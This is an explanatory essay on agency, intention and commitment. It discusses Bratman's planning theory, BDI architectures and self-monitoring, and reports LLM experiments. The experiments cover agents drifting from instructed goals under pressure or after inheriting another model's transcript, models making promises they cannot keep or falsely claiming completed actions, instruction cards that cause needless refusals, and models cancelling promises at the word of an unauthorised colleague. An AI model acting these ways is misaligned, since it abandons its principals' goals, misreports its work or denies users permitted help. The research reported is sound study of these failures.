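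Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and a score that depends only on the shares the agent holds at time t:

GD(t) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable investments − unsuitable investments) / total budget

An agent with 80% in suitable shares and 20% in unsuitable ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. An agent with only unsuitable shares scores 1. An agent that corrects its mistakes can return to 0.

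Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near 0. Menon and colleagues then gave the other models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue for ten steps as if they had made the earlier trades themselves. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the unsuitable shares and generally drifted further. "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they act, did better but often recovered only partly. The table shows which models reliably followed the instructed goal in each test.

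| Test | Models that reliably followed the goal |
|---|---|
| 30 steps of pressure | All except GPT-4o-mini |
| Taking over after GPT-4o-mini drifted under pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini |
| Taking over after GPT-4o-mini spent 16 steps on a temporary goal | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) |
| The same, after 32 steps | GPT-5.1 |
| Continuing their own run after the experimenters rewrote the instructions | GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) |

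Qwen3-235B was among the models most likely to adopt another model's drift, even though it kept to the original instructions more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini when a user's message directly contradicted them. A tendency to obey the developer over the user therefore did not explain the differences between models. Drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room where the agent had to put insured patients first, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over a transcript produced under pressure.

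Drift could mean that a model has no goal, has a weak one, or takes its goal from whatever is in its context. The results are evidence against the first explanation. A system with no goal would hardly trade so consistently for 30 steps despite emails urging it to do the opposite. When the experimenters rewrote the instructions partway through, models almost always followed either the old goal or the new one completely.

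Some of the partial recoveries are consistent with a weak goal. After the temporary phase, several models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the unsuitable shares they already had. They had recovered fully in other tests, so they were probably able to do so here. Unclear instructions explain some of the other failures, since GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt didn't say that the budget included shares it already held, and stopped drifting when the prompt did.

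A borrowed goal better explains the behaviour of Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash. Arguments against the goal barely changed what they did, but a record of what they had apparently been doing changed it a great deal. A person with amnesia who found months of his own trades in low-emission shares might also reasonably conclude that he was supposed to reduce emissions. Such a goal is the system's own while it guides the system, as the courier's is, but it lasts only as long as the record supports it. GPT-5.1 kept to its instructions even when the record conflicted with them.

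Some drift may instead reflect goals that a model acquired in training. In the emergency room, an agent counted as drifting if it moved critically ill patients, who had a 20% chance of dying at each step, ahead of insured patients with minor complaints. Arike and colleagues likewise found that pressure worked better when it appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which developers train models to be. The drift scores measure only how far an agent departed from its instructions, so an agent that had lost its goal could get the same score as one acting on an older goal. Arike and colleagues also asked each agent at the end of a run what its goal was. In their hardest test, which combined the switch of goals with pressure, the agents should by then have been reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini usually named a goal close to maximising profits, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

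## What do commitments add to beliefs and desires?

A goal can last for years without becoming a commitment. Someone may spend two decades wanting to see Lisbon, and know which flights go there, without ever deciding to go. Once she decides to go in June, she looks for a hotel, turns down an invitation that conflicts with the trip, and stops asking herself whether Rome would be nicer. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman based his *planning theory* of intention on changes like these.

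Davidson's original account could not accommodate commitments. He treated an intention as a way of describing an action in terms of the desire and belief behind it, but someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is no action yet to describe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* entry, Davidson later accepted that people can intend something without having begun it, and identified the intention with an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable. Bratman objected that people often choose between two options when they think neither is better. If intending an option requires judging it better than the other, they can't choose at all. If it requires only judging it at least as good, they could intend both, even knowing that they can do only one.

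### What an intention does

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, give the example of a woman who decides to read a certain book today. Her intention has three effects on her later thinking:

- It sets her a problem of means. She has to get hold of the book, so she considers whether to borrow it from the library or buy it.
- It rules out incompatible options. If she decides to buy the book with cash, she can't also plan to spend all her cash at lunch. In *The Stability of Intentions*, Bratman's name for this is a "filter of admissibility".
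- It resists reconsideration. Unless something important changes, she doesn't keep asking whether to read the book at all.

Intentions have to meet requirements that desires don't. A person can rationally want both to read a book today and to spend the whole day in the garden, but it would be a mistake to intend both. It would also be a mistake if the day were nearly over and she still intended to read the book but hadn't thought about how to get it.

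Her plan can be incomplete at first. She doesn't have to choose a route to the bookshop when she decides to go there, and settling every detail then would waste effort because she can't foresee everything that might happen on the way. But she has to fill in the details in time to act on them.

Bratman wrote in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that "we are planning creatures", and he and his colleagues later argued that people and robots need intentions because thinking takes time. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out the best course of action at every instant, but the longer a real agent spends comparing its options, the more likely it is that the world has changed and the comparison is out of date. An intention reduces the thinking left to do. It also lets people decide in advance for moments when they will be rushed or tempted, and lets them rely on one another.

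### Two bombers

Bratman used a wartime example to separate what people intend from what they merely expect. Terror Bomber plans to kill the children in a school to frighten the enemy into surrender. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will also kill the children in the school next door. He weighs this against the military gain and goes ahead. Both men expect the children to die, and both want to win the war.

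The three effects of an intention show the difference:

1. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for instance by finding out when they are in school. Strategic Bomber has no such problem to solve.
2. Suppose that each man considers moving some troops, and realises that the enemy would respond by evacuating the school. Terror Bomber has to reject the idea because it conflicts with his plan. Strategic Bomber can move the troops and bomb the factory anyway.
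3. If the children turn out to be in another building, Terror Bomber will change his target. Strategic Bomber won't.

One can accept that the two men have different intentions and still doubt that this makes Strategic Bomber's act more permissible. The test also helps with Anscombe's man at the pump, who poisons a household and says he was only doing his job. On Bratman's account, his saying so doesn't settle what he intended, because it matters what he would have done if the poison had run out. If he would have fetched more, he intended to poison the household.

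### Are desires and beliefs enough?

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that an intention is just a desire in the right circumstances. On his account, a person intends an outcome if:

1. she desires it;
2. she believes that a certain situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way in that situation would make the outcome more likely; and
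3. she would start behaving in that way, without further reasoning, once she believed that the situation had arrived.

The motivational force behind a behaviour is the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the behaviour raises the probability of satisfying it. If the desire to see Lisbon has a strength of 10, and buying a ticket raises the probability of getting there from 0.2 to 0.9, the motivational force behind buying the ticket is 10 × 0.7 = 7.

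Sinhababu thinks this explains everything Bratman noticed. Desires lead us to look for means because they direct our attention, so someone locked out of his house starts thinking about ways in. We don't usually reconsider our intentions, but the same is true of our beliefs, so this needs no special explanation. And we avoid incompatible plans because we have beliefs about what we are going to do. If Mike believes at eight in the morning that a strange urge will take him to the library at noon, he won't arrange to be anywhere else then, even though he doesn't yet intend to go.

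The account also explains why some intentions are unstable. A hungry man who intends to eat three pies may change his mind after the first one because his desire has weakened, even though he has learned nothing new.

The explanation of incompatible plans is less convincing. Strategic Bomber believes that the children will die just as firmly as Terror Bomber does, but only Terror Bomber has to reject the troop movement. Sinhababu can reply that only Terror Bomber wants the deaths, as a means to victory. That distinguishes the two men, but it means that the desire, not the belief about the future, explains why Terror Bomber rejects the troop movement.

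Ties between desires are also a problem. Someone who has picked one of two equally attractive hotels normally stops comparing them, even though she still likes both equally. Sinhababu describes a woman who changes her mind several times between vodka and tequila on her way to the bar, because small fluctuations change which desire is stronger. This explains wavering well, but it makes it harder to explain why most people stick with their choice.

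However, Sinhababu largely accepts Bratman's description of what intentions do. His own account explains how human minds produce intentions, and he allows that engineers could follow Bratman and build machines whose intentions are not made of beliefs and desires. For deciding whether a system has commitments, what they do matters more than what they are made of.

### Can deciding to do something create a reason to do it?

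Suppose someone decides, for no good reason, to drive to the coast in a dangerous storm. If deciding gave her a new reason to go, that added reason might make the trip reasonable. But it seems absurd that a foolish decision could justify itself, a problem philosophers call *bootstrapping*.

The problem is worst for those who reduce intentions to strong desires. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, considers someone who intends to mow a lawn and therefore has a reason to refuel the mower. Robert Audi held that intending to mow the lawn involves wanting to do it more than anything else. If our desires give us reasons, Audi's view explains why refuelling the mower is rational, but it would also seem to give the driver a reason to set out into the storm.

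Bratman held that intentions shape how we weigh our other reasons but are not additional reasons themselves. He thought the habit of letting them do this was worth having because it usually gets us more of what we want. Critics compare this to defending a rule because it usually does good. If the benefits of the habit justify every decision that follows from it, then the bootstrapping problem returns, and intending to do something can make it rational even when we had no good reason to do it. If they don't, the theory recommends a habit that will sometimes make us act irrationally.

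Bratman later adopted the philosopher John Broome's proposal that it is irrational to intend to reach the coast and believe that this requires driving while not intending to drive. The woman can avoid this combination by giving up the trip, so her decision doesn't give her a reason to go. This seems to be the right answer to bootstrapping, but it doesn't explain why she should ever keep a plan that she could equally well drop. To explain that, Bratman still needs to appeal to the practical benefits of stability. In some cases, a decision may create a reason harmlessly. Once she has picked one of the two hotels, her choice might give her a reason to go there, since going there would have been reasonable anyway.

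Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle* (1983) raises a different difficulty. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A perfectly reliable machine will read your intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by morning. You keep it even if you don't drink. Forming the intention is hard because you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink.

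*Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* (Wapner, 2024) treats the puzzle as a calculation and replaces the perfect machine with a lie detector. Wapner puts the accuracy of current detectors at 70 to 80%. At 75%, someone who truthfully says she intends to drink the toxin can expect 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000, and someone who lies can expect $250,000. The intention is therefore worth $500,000, but knowing this doesn't help anyone form it. Wapner concludes that a model that recommends an irrational act is no use to a rational player.

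The puzzle is awkward for Bratman because he defends commitments by their benefits, and the intention to drink would be extremely beneficial. David Gauthier argued that a rational person would form the intention and then drink, since people who follow this plan end up better off than those who can't. Bratman disagreed, because by the afternoon the money is safe and you control only whether you get ill. He seems right. A commitment can keep you to a plan despite boredom or a passing temptation, but not when you know from the start that there will be no point in carrying it out. A contract with a huge penalty for not drinking would give you a reason to drink, which is why Kavka's rules forbid such arrangements. A further problem is whether people can predict their own choices in such cases.

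### Persistent goals

Computer scientists took up Bratman's theory because they wanted to build machines that could plan without endlessly reconsidering. In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, tried to state exactly when an agent may give up a goal. Their central idea is the *persistent goal*:

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p)]

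Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and □ means "always". In words, agent x has a persistent goal that p if it wants p to become true, believes p is not true yet, and will not drop the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. Roughly, an agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of doing it while believing it is about to do it, so doing it by accident doesn't achieve the goal. Cohen and Levesque also let a goal depend on a further condition, which allows the agent to drop the goal if it stops believing the condition holds. For example, a robot could keep the goal of fetching a cup only as long as it believes somebody wants one.

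Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, pointed out that Cohen and Levesque's system wrongly requires an agent to adopt as a goal anything it believes is inevitable. Someone who believes that having a tooth filled always hurts would then have pain as a goal, and Strategic Bomber would have the children's deaths as one of his.

Rao and Georgeff solved the problem by representing beliefs, goals and intentions as separate sets of possible worlds, each with a future that branches wherever the agent has a choice. An agent believes whatever is true in all of its belief worlds, and has as a goal whatever is true in all of its goal worlds. Every belief world must have a matching goal world with some of the branches removed, so the agent always believes its goals are possible. But there may also be goal worlds that match no belief world. Fillings don't hurt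 in one of these extra worlds, so the patient doesn't have pain as a goal, although she is certain that it will come. The system is still highly idealised. For example, its agents intend every logical truth.

Rao and Georgeff then defined three kinds of commitment:

| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until ... | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | BEL(p) |
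| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(◇p) |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(◇p) |

(◇p means that there is at least one possible future in which p comes about.)

Rao and Georgeff assumed that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent gives up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so under this assumption it will eventually believe that. They noted that the proof works whether or not the agent ever acts on its intention, which makes the theorem less useful than it looks. They then proved a better result for a single-minded agent that does only what it intends to do. Such an agent will come to believe it has succeeded, as long as nothing that happens along the way upsets its expectations.

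This result also deals with a puzzle that Drew McDermott posed in 1982. Little Nell is tied to a railway track. Her rescuer forms a plan to save her, infers that she will be safe, and drops the plan because there is nothing left to do. Rao and Georgeff's agent avoids this mistake because it believes only that it will succeed *if* it keeps acting as it intends.

### A robot fetches a cup

Programs that store beliefs, desires and intentions separately are known as *belief-desire-intention* or BDI programs. One that follows Bratman and colleagues' design repeats a loop like this:

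1. Observe the surroundings and update beliefs.
2. Drop any intention that has succeeded or become impossible.
3. List new options, including ways of completing unfinished plans and any opportunities or threats that have just appeared.
4. Filter out options that conflict with existing plans, unless they are important enough to trigger an *override*.
5. Compare the remaining options and adopt the best as intentions.
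6. Carry out the next step of the current plan, and go back to 1.

The filter in step 4 has to be much quicker than the comparison in step 5, or it would save no time. Some mistakes are acceptable. For example, a filter that only checks whether two tasks need the robot in different places at the same time would miss other conflicts, but it would be very fast.

Suppose Anna asks a robot for the blue cup on the kitchen table. The robot intends to bring her the cup and, as a means to that, to pick it up. While it is on its way, somebody asks it to mop the hall at once. This conflicts with fetching the cup, so the filter removes the request and the robot doesn't consider it. Dealing with smoke from the toaster would also conflict with the plan, but the smoke would trigger the override, and the robot would then have to decide which matters more.

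When the robot reaches the kitchen, somebody has moved the cup to a shelf. The robot can no longer pick it up from the table, so it drops that intention. But it still intends to bring Anna the cup, so it has to find another way to get it, and it plans a route to the shelf. If it had been committed only to the sequence of movements, it would have closed its gripper where the cup used to be and gone on to the study without it.

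Suppose that the cup falls off the shelf and shatters. A single-minded robot gives up, but a blindly committed one keeps its intention to bring the cup. Since Rao and Georgeff require agents to believe that what they intend is possible, it can do this only by refusing to believe that the cup is broken. If instead the cup is intact but Anna says she no longer wants it, an open-minded robot can drop the goal and therefore the intention. A single-minded robot still brings her the cup, because doing so is still possible.

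### Bold and cautious agents

The robot discovered that somebody had moved the cup only because it looked. Looking and reconsidering take time, so a designer has to decide how often the robot should do them. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this choice in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and disappear at random. An agent scored points by reaching a hole before it vanished. *Bold* agents finished their current plan before reconsidering it, while *cautious* agents reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured what share of the available points each agent collected.

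Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed fast, provided planning took little time. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a hole is 12 steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making or reviewing a plan takes two. A bold agent gets there in 2 + 12 = 14 units, and a cautious one in 12 × 3 = 36. But if the hole vanishes during the third step, the cautious agent can choose another target after 9 units, while the bold one keeps walking to the empty square until 14 units have passed.

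A mixed strategy can beat both. Bold agents did better when they also reconsidered whenever their target disappeared, which is the kind of event Bratman and colleagues' override is meant to detect. Tileworld is very simple, and its agents don't have to cooperate or finish long projects, which are two of the main things Bratman said plans help with. The experiments do confirm his more basic point that the right amount of stability depends on how fast the world changes and how long it takes to think.

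### Commitments to other people

So far, the commitments have all been personal, and whoever made one could drop it. A promise is different, because the person who made it can't cancel it just by changing his mind. In 1999 the computer scientist Munindar Singh proposed describing such *social commitments* by who owes what to whom. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, write them as:

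c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

In a commitment, a debtor owes a creditor an action once a condition holds. The debtor must then act within a set period, unless released. If a plumber promises Anna to mend her boiler within two days of a part arriving, the plumber is the debtor, Anna is the creditor, and the arrival of the part is the condition. Anna can release the plumber from the promise, but he can't release himself.

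A social commitment doesn't require an intention. A plumber who agreed to do a repair for Anna still owes it to her even if he never meant to come. A company still owes its bank the money after everyone who signed the loan agreement has left. Owing something is therefore poor evidence that a system has intentions of its own, and keeping track of what it owes is better evidence.

### Promises that a system can't keep

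A chatbot that runs only when the user sends a message may still agree to remind the user about something tomorrow. Tang and colleagues call this an *empty commitment*. Unlike a broken promise, it already has no chance of being kept when the chatbot makes it.

They wrote or collected 293 requests that invite such promises, such as to remind the user to pay the rent or to remember an allergy for next time. They tried these in five setups. One had no tools, one had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and the other three each added one more ability to the basic tools. The table gives the failure rates for four small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) when nobody told them what their setup allowed.

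| Setup | Responses that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to human staff | 23.7% |

In the bare setup, the model made a promise it couldn't keep in 37.2% of responses and falsely claimed to have already done something in another 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4% of responses. It usually said it couldn't do what the user wanted, or explained how the user could do it.

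The exact failure rates are uncertain, partly because GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the responses, including its own, and human annotators disagreed with many of the failures it reported. If the annotators were right every time, the rate for the small models would still be at least 31.5%. Also, more than half of the requests were written for the experiment, and these led to more failures than real requests did. In the bare setup, the models failed on 26.2% of requests that people had originally made to voice assistants.

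Tang and colleagues tried three remedies: telling the models in plain sentences what the setup allowed, giving them a card of instructions (such as never to promise an action they hadn't scheduled), and having a second program check each reply and return bad ones to the model for rewriting. The figures are changes in percentage points for the small models.

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Needless refusals, with a scheduler |
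|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Card of instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The card made models turn down requests for reminders that they could have set. Checking and rewriting replies worked best, but it requires an extra check of every reply, and the program rewrote 29.2% of them. If a model promises a reminder but doesn't schedule it, the program only removes the promise from the reply and doesn't set the reminder.

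The failures with a scheduler are particularly relevant to Bratman's theory. The small models failed to use the scheduler for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, not counting replies that mainly asked the user for details. Someone who really intends to remind a friend about the rent has to find a way to do it, and setting an alarm solves that problem. A model that promises the reminder but ignores the scheduler has produced the words that normally express an intention without taking the step that the intention should lead to. A model with no tools can't carry any plan past the end of its reply, so a commitment would have no later action to control.

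Models also mishandle being released from a promise. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran scripted office chats in which an assistant promised to do something for one person, such as booking a room once the agenda was final, and someone then tried to cancel the promise. With no stated policy on who could cancel, the small model Qwen3.5-9B kept the promise in 69% of runs after the person it was made to had cancelled it. It typically replied that it understood and wouldn't book the room, then booked it when the agenda was ready. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never kept a promise that this person had cancelled, but in 89% of runs it dropped the promise because a colleague with no right to cancel told it to. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%.

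A paragraph explaining who may cancel a promise greatly improved the larger models, but Qwen3.5-9B kept booking rooms that nobody wanted. Wei and colleagues had five models keep a written list of what they owed, and four of them stopped carrying out cancelled promises. GPT-6 Luna behaved correctly in 83% of cases with both the paragraph and the list, compared with 49% with the paragraph alone. Knowing the rules about promises and remembering which promises still stand seem to be separate abilities.

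### Changing a plan halfway

Dropping a whole plan whenever somebody changes their mind is wasteful. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) considers an agent that has searched for hotels, filtered the results by location, and then filtered them by rating. If the user asks it to check the reviews too, the agent can keep all of this work. If the user no longer cares about luxury, it can keep the search and the location filter but not the rating filter. If the user now wants to be near the airport, it has to redo the location filter, and also the rating filter, because it applied that one to the wrong hotels.

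The last case is the hardest because the requirement about ratings hasn't changed, so an agent that looks at that step by itself will wrongly keep the result. Chowdhury proves that any fixed rule that examines each step in isolation will sometimes keep outdated results or discard good ones. He proposes having a language model classify the user's change once, then using an ordinary program to find the steps that depend on it.

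On 1,080 simulated travel tasks, a program with perfect information about how the user had changed their mind always reached the right answer and cost 43% less than starting again. Keeping every earlier result gave the right answer only 67% of the time. GPT-4o achieved 44% of the possible savings when it judged each step separately and 90% when it classified the change once, even though the users' messages were worded indirectly. The method requires a record of which requirement each step was based on. The changes of mind were also artificial, so real users may be harder to follow.

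In a smaller test with GPT-5, the model passed 11% of tasks whether it started again or kept its earlier work and the full conversation. It passed 52% when Chowdhury replaced the conversation with a short statement of what was done and what remained. This fits the experiments on goal drift, in which a record of past behaviour often led models to depart from their instructions. A plan contains some of the same information as a transcript, but also specifies what is still to be done, which a transcript does not.

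### Agents without commitments

Bratman didn't think that every action needs a plan. Someone who spontaneously catches a ball thrown by a friend does so intentionally, without having decided to beforehand. Critics complain that Bratman therefore has no single explanation of what makes actions intentional, since plans explain only some of them. That is a problem for a theory of intentional action, but the fact that some intentional actions need no plan suggests that commitments are not necessary for agency. A bacterium swimming towards sugar could then be an agent even though it has nothing to decide or reconsider.

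An agent with unlimited computing power could also do without most commitments. It could recalculate what to do at every instant, and it would clearly still be acting. So real agents need commitments mostly because they are limited, not because agency itself requires them, although even an unlimited agent might benefit from making promises that others could rely on.

Limited agents often need more than a lasting goal. For example, a delivery robot might start halfway between two bridges, with a parcel to deliver across the canal. It recalculates the best route after every metre, and its estimates of the traffic on the bridges keep changing slightly, so it repeatedly sets off for one bridge and then turns back towards the other. Its goal never changes, and every turn is reasonable given its latest estimate. The robot is still an agent, but it may never deliver the parcel unless it can settle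 on a bridge.

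## What is self-monitoring, and how much of it does an agent need?

*Self-monitoring* means checking one's actions and their results against one's aims or expectations, and correcting course. For example, a delivery robot that has chosen to cross a bridge may still fail because its wheels slip on wet leaves. Unless it checks where it is, it will keep driving as though nothing had happened.

### A target, a reading, a comparison and a correction

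The simplest kind of self-monitoring is *feedback control*. A thermostat has a target range of 19 to 21 degrees. It reads the temperature, compares the reading with the target, and corrects any error by switching the boiler on or off. Many controllers also match the size of the correction to the size of the error:

correction = k × (target − reading)

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner should be 40 centimetres from a wall but is 60 centimetres away. If k is 0.5, it moves 10 centimetres closer, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. If somebody kicks it, the same rule brings it back, even if its designers never thought about kicks. Without feedback, it could only drive 20 centimetres and stop, and would end up in the wrong place whenever its wheels slipped.

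If each reading is one step out of date, the vacuum cleaner ends up too close to the wall. It moves 10 centimetres, then another 10 because it is still responding to the old error, and then 5 more.

A system can also monitor different things. The vacuum cleaner might monitor its results by sensing whether the floor is still dirty. It might monitor its movement by checking that its wheels turned as far as they should have. Or it might monitor its decision-making by checking whether it knows enough about the room to choose a route. A dirty floor shows only that something has gone wrong, while the other two checks help to show whether the fault lay in the movement or the choice of route.

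### Frankfurt's spider and the coasting driver

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Frankfurt argued that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the agent guides it while it is happening, whatever caused it. He began with *purposive* behaviour, which some mechanism would adjust if other forces interfered. The adjustment must also have a different explanation from the interference. Water running downhill flows round a rock, but gravity both brings it to the rock and carries it past, so its course is not purposive. When somebody opens a window and the boiler comes on, the cold air explains the drop in temperature, but the thermostat explains the heating.

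Purposive movement isn't always action. In an example of Frankfurt's that Carter discusses, a person's pupils widen as the light fades, but the person isn't guiding them. In Frankfurt's best-known example, a spider moves its legs when it walks. If a boy tied strings to its legs and pulled them in the same pattern, the legs would move the same way, but the spider wouldn't be walking. Frankfurt thought this was the same contrast as the one between raising an arm and having it go up, and that it doesn't depend on intentions. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* raises the objection that spiders may have intentions. Even if they do, we can tell the two cases apart without knowing that they do.

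An agent can guide its behavior without constantly correcting it. Frankfurt described a driver coasting downhill who is satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls. The driver is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to intervene. He is no longer guiding it if he has fallen asleep, or if the brakes and steering have failed without his knowing.

In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) argues that it helps that guidance can be passive, because if controlling a movement were always something the agent did, we would be explaining action in terms of another action. He also thinks guidance explains what goes wrong in deviant causal chains. Davidson's climber does not intentionally let go of the rope, because he has lost control of his hands. In another example, a man shoots at his enemy, and the noise wakes a herd of wild pigs that trample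 the enemy to death. The man controls the shot but not the pigs, so he fires intentionally but does not intentionally kill his enemy in this way.

Di Nucci concludes that we should stop defining actions by the mental states that cause them. Defenders of the standard theory can reply that intentions guide movements as well as starting them. The climber does seem to lack this guidance, but Frankfurt still needs to explain why the person isn't guiding the pupil when its mechanism compensates for changes in the light. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticises recent attempts to do without mental causes and recommends returning to Anscombe's approach.

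### Tomasello's four kinds of agent

In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello treats agents as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how to pursue them, and monitor how well their behaviour is working. He distinguishes four kinds of agent, in the order he thinks they evolved, each adding a further level of control.

| Kind of agent | Example | What it adds | Typical decision |
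|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Lizard | Control of action by feedback | Whether to act |
| Intentional | Squirrel | Planning, and holding back the actions it rejects | Which action to take |
| Rational | Chimpanzee | Checking its own planning and decisions | Whether an earlier decision was right |
| Socially normative | Human | Partners and groups who regulate one another | What we should do together |

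"Goal-directed" has a weaker meaning here than in the experiments on rats and levers. A rat that stops pressing the lever because it has learned that the pellets are bad is closer to Tomasello's intentional agents.

The difference between deciding whether to act and deciding which action to take is easiest to see in babies. In *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation*, Tomasello (2024) argues that children go through similar stages. An eight-month-old who sees a toy disappear under a cloth will pull the cloth away. But if she has found the toy there and then sees somebody hide it under a second cloth, she often looks under the first one again. Babies don't reliably search in the new place until about 11 months. According to Tomasello, the younger baby is only deciding whether to reach for something attractive, whereas the older one compares two possibilities and holds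 back from the wrong one.

People also monitor each other. Two people carrying a table watch each other's grip, and each complains if the other lets go. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* describes this as feedback control that runs between people as well as within each of them.

### Do apes know when they don't know?

Part of the evidence for the step to rational agency comes from an experiment by Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter, which Tomasello (2022) describes in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*. They hid food in one of two opaque tubes and let chimpanzees and orangutans choose one. Apes that had watched the hiding usually chose at once, while those that hadn't often bent down and looked into the tubes first. Tomasello takes this to show that they noticed they lacked information and tried to get it.

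A simpler explanation is that the apes followed a rule of taking the food if they had seen it and searching if they hadn't. This rule doesn't require an ape to monitor its own decisions. But later experiments count against this explanation. Call found that apes looked more often when the food was more valuable or when more time had passed since they learned where it was. They didn't look if they had heard the food rattle in one of the tubes. If they looked into one tube and found it empty, they chose the other without checking it.

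These results are inconsistent with the simple rule, but a more sophisticated one could explain them. Suppose the food is worth 10 to the ape and the effort of looking subtracts 1. Guessing between two tubes is worth 5 on average, and looking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the ape should look. If the food is worth only 1, guessing is worth 0.5 and looking is worth nothing, so it should guess. An ape can act on these values if it has some estimate of where the food is, without representing its own ignorance. The philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist David Williams suggest that the apes are responding to feelings such as uncertainty and effort, not monitoring their own thoughts. Similarly, *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* points out that a process can monitor and control other mental processes without representing them as mental states.

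Another experiment fits Tomasello's account better. Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues let apes choose where they thought the best food was, then showed them evidence that it might be somewhere else. Many checked the first place again before making a final choice. They were reviewing their first decision, as Tomasello says rational agents do. But they may have been thinking only about the food, not about their own beliefs. The experiments therefore give better evidence for an extra level of control than for any kind of self-knowledge.

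### Why people can't tickle themselves

People monitor their own movements too, mostly without noticing. According to the *comparator model*, the brain doesn't just wait for feedback but predicts it. *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* uses the example of lifting a hand from one's lap:

1. The brain estimates where the hand is and represents where it should be.
2. It works out a command that would move the hand there and sends it to the muscles.
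3. It uses a copy of the command, called an *efference copy*, to predict what the movement will feel and look like. The process that makes this prediction is a *forward model*.
4. It compares the prediction with the sensations that arrive. If they match, the sensations feel weaker. If they don't, the brain can correct the movement or put the difference down to something outside the body.

Prediction helps with late readings because the brain can start correcting a movement before an error signal arrives from the senses. It also helps the brain distinguish changes in the world from changes we cause ourselves. When we turn our eyes, the image on the retina moves, but the room doesn't seem to. *The roles of vision and proprioception in spatial tuning of sensory attenuation* notes that without such predictions we would constantly feel dizzy.

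The best-known evidence is that people can't tickle themselves. According to the comparator model, the brain predicts the touch of one's own fingers and reduces the sensation. Knoetsch and Zimmermann (2021) point out in *The spatial specificity of sensory attenuation for self-touch* that a touch from somebody else still tickles when we expect it, so knowing what is coming isn't enough. *Temporal adaptation of sensory attenuation for self-touch* describes an experiment in which self-touch felt weaker only when the person actively made the movement. Both findings suggest that the motor command matters.

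But the prediction may not have to match exactly. *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* reports that people being tickled by someone else felt less ticklish, and took longer to laugh or cry out, if they touched themselves at the same time. If an exact match were needed, the other person's touch should have tickled as much as ever. The experimenters suggest that touching oneself dampens touch more generally. This is a problem for the usual explanation of tickling, but it doesn't show that the brain makes no predictions.

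### Does intending an action change when it seems to happen?

Someone who presses a switch usually feels that she turned on the light. Psychologists call this feeling the *sense of agency*. Delaying or distorting the result weakens the feeling, as we would expect from the comparator model. People's reports of such feelings can be unreliable, so researchers have looked for an indirect measure.

*Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002) reports an experiment on when people perceive their own actions and the effects of those actions. Nine people watched a clock hand that went round every 2.56 seconds. They pressed a key whenever they liked, heard a tone a quarter of a second later, and reported where the hand had been at the press or at the tone. Compared with trials in which each event happened alone, the press seemed to come 15 milliseconds later and the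 tone 46 milliseconds earlier, so the perceived gap between them shrank by 61 milliseconds. The paper calls this effect *intentional binding*.

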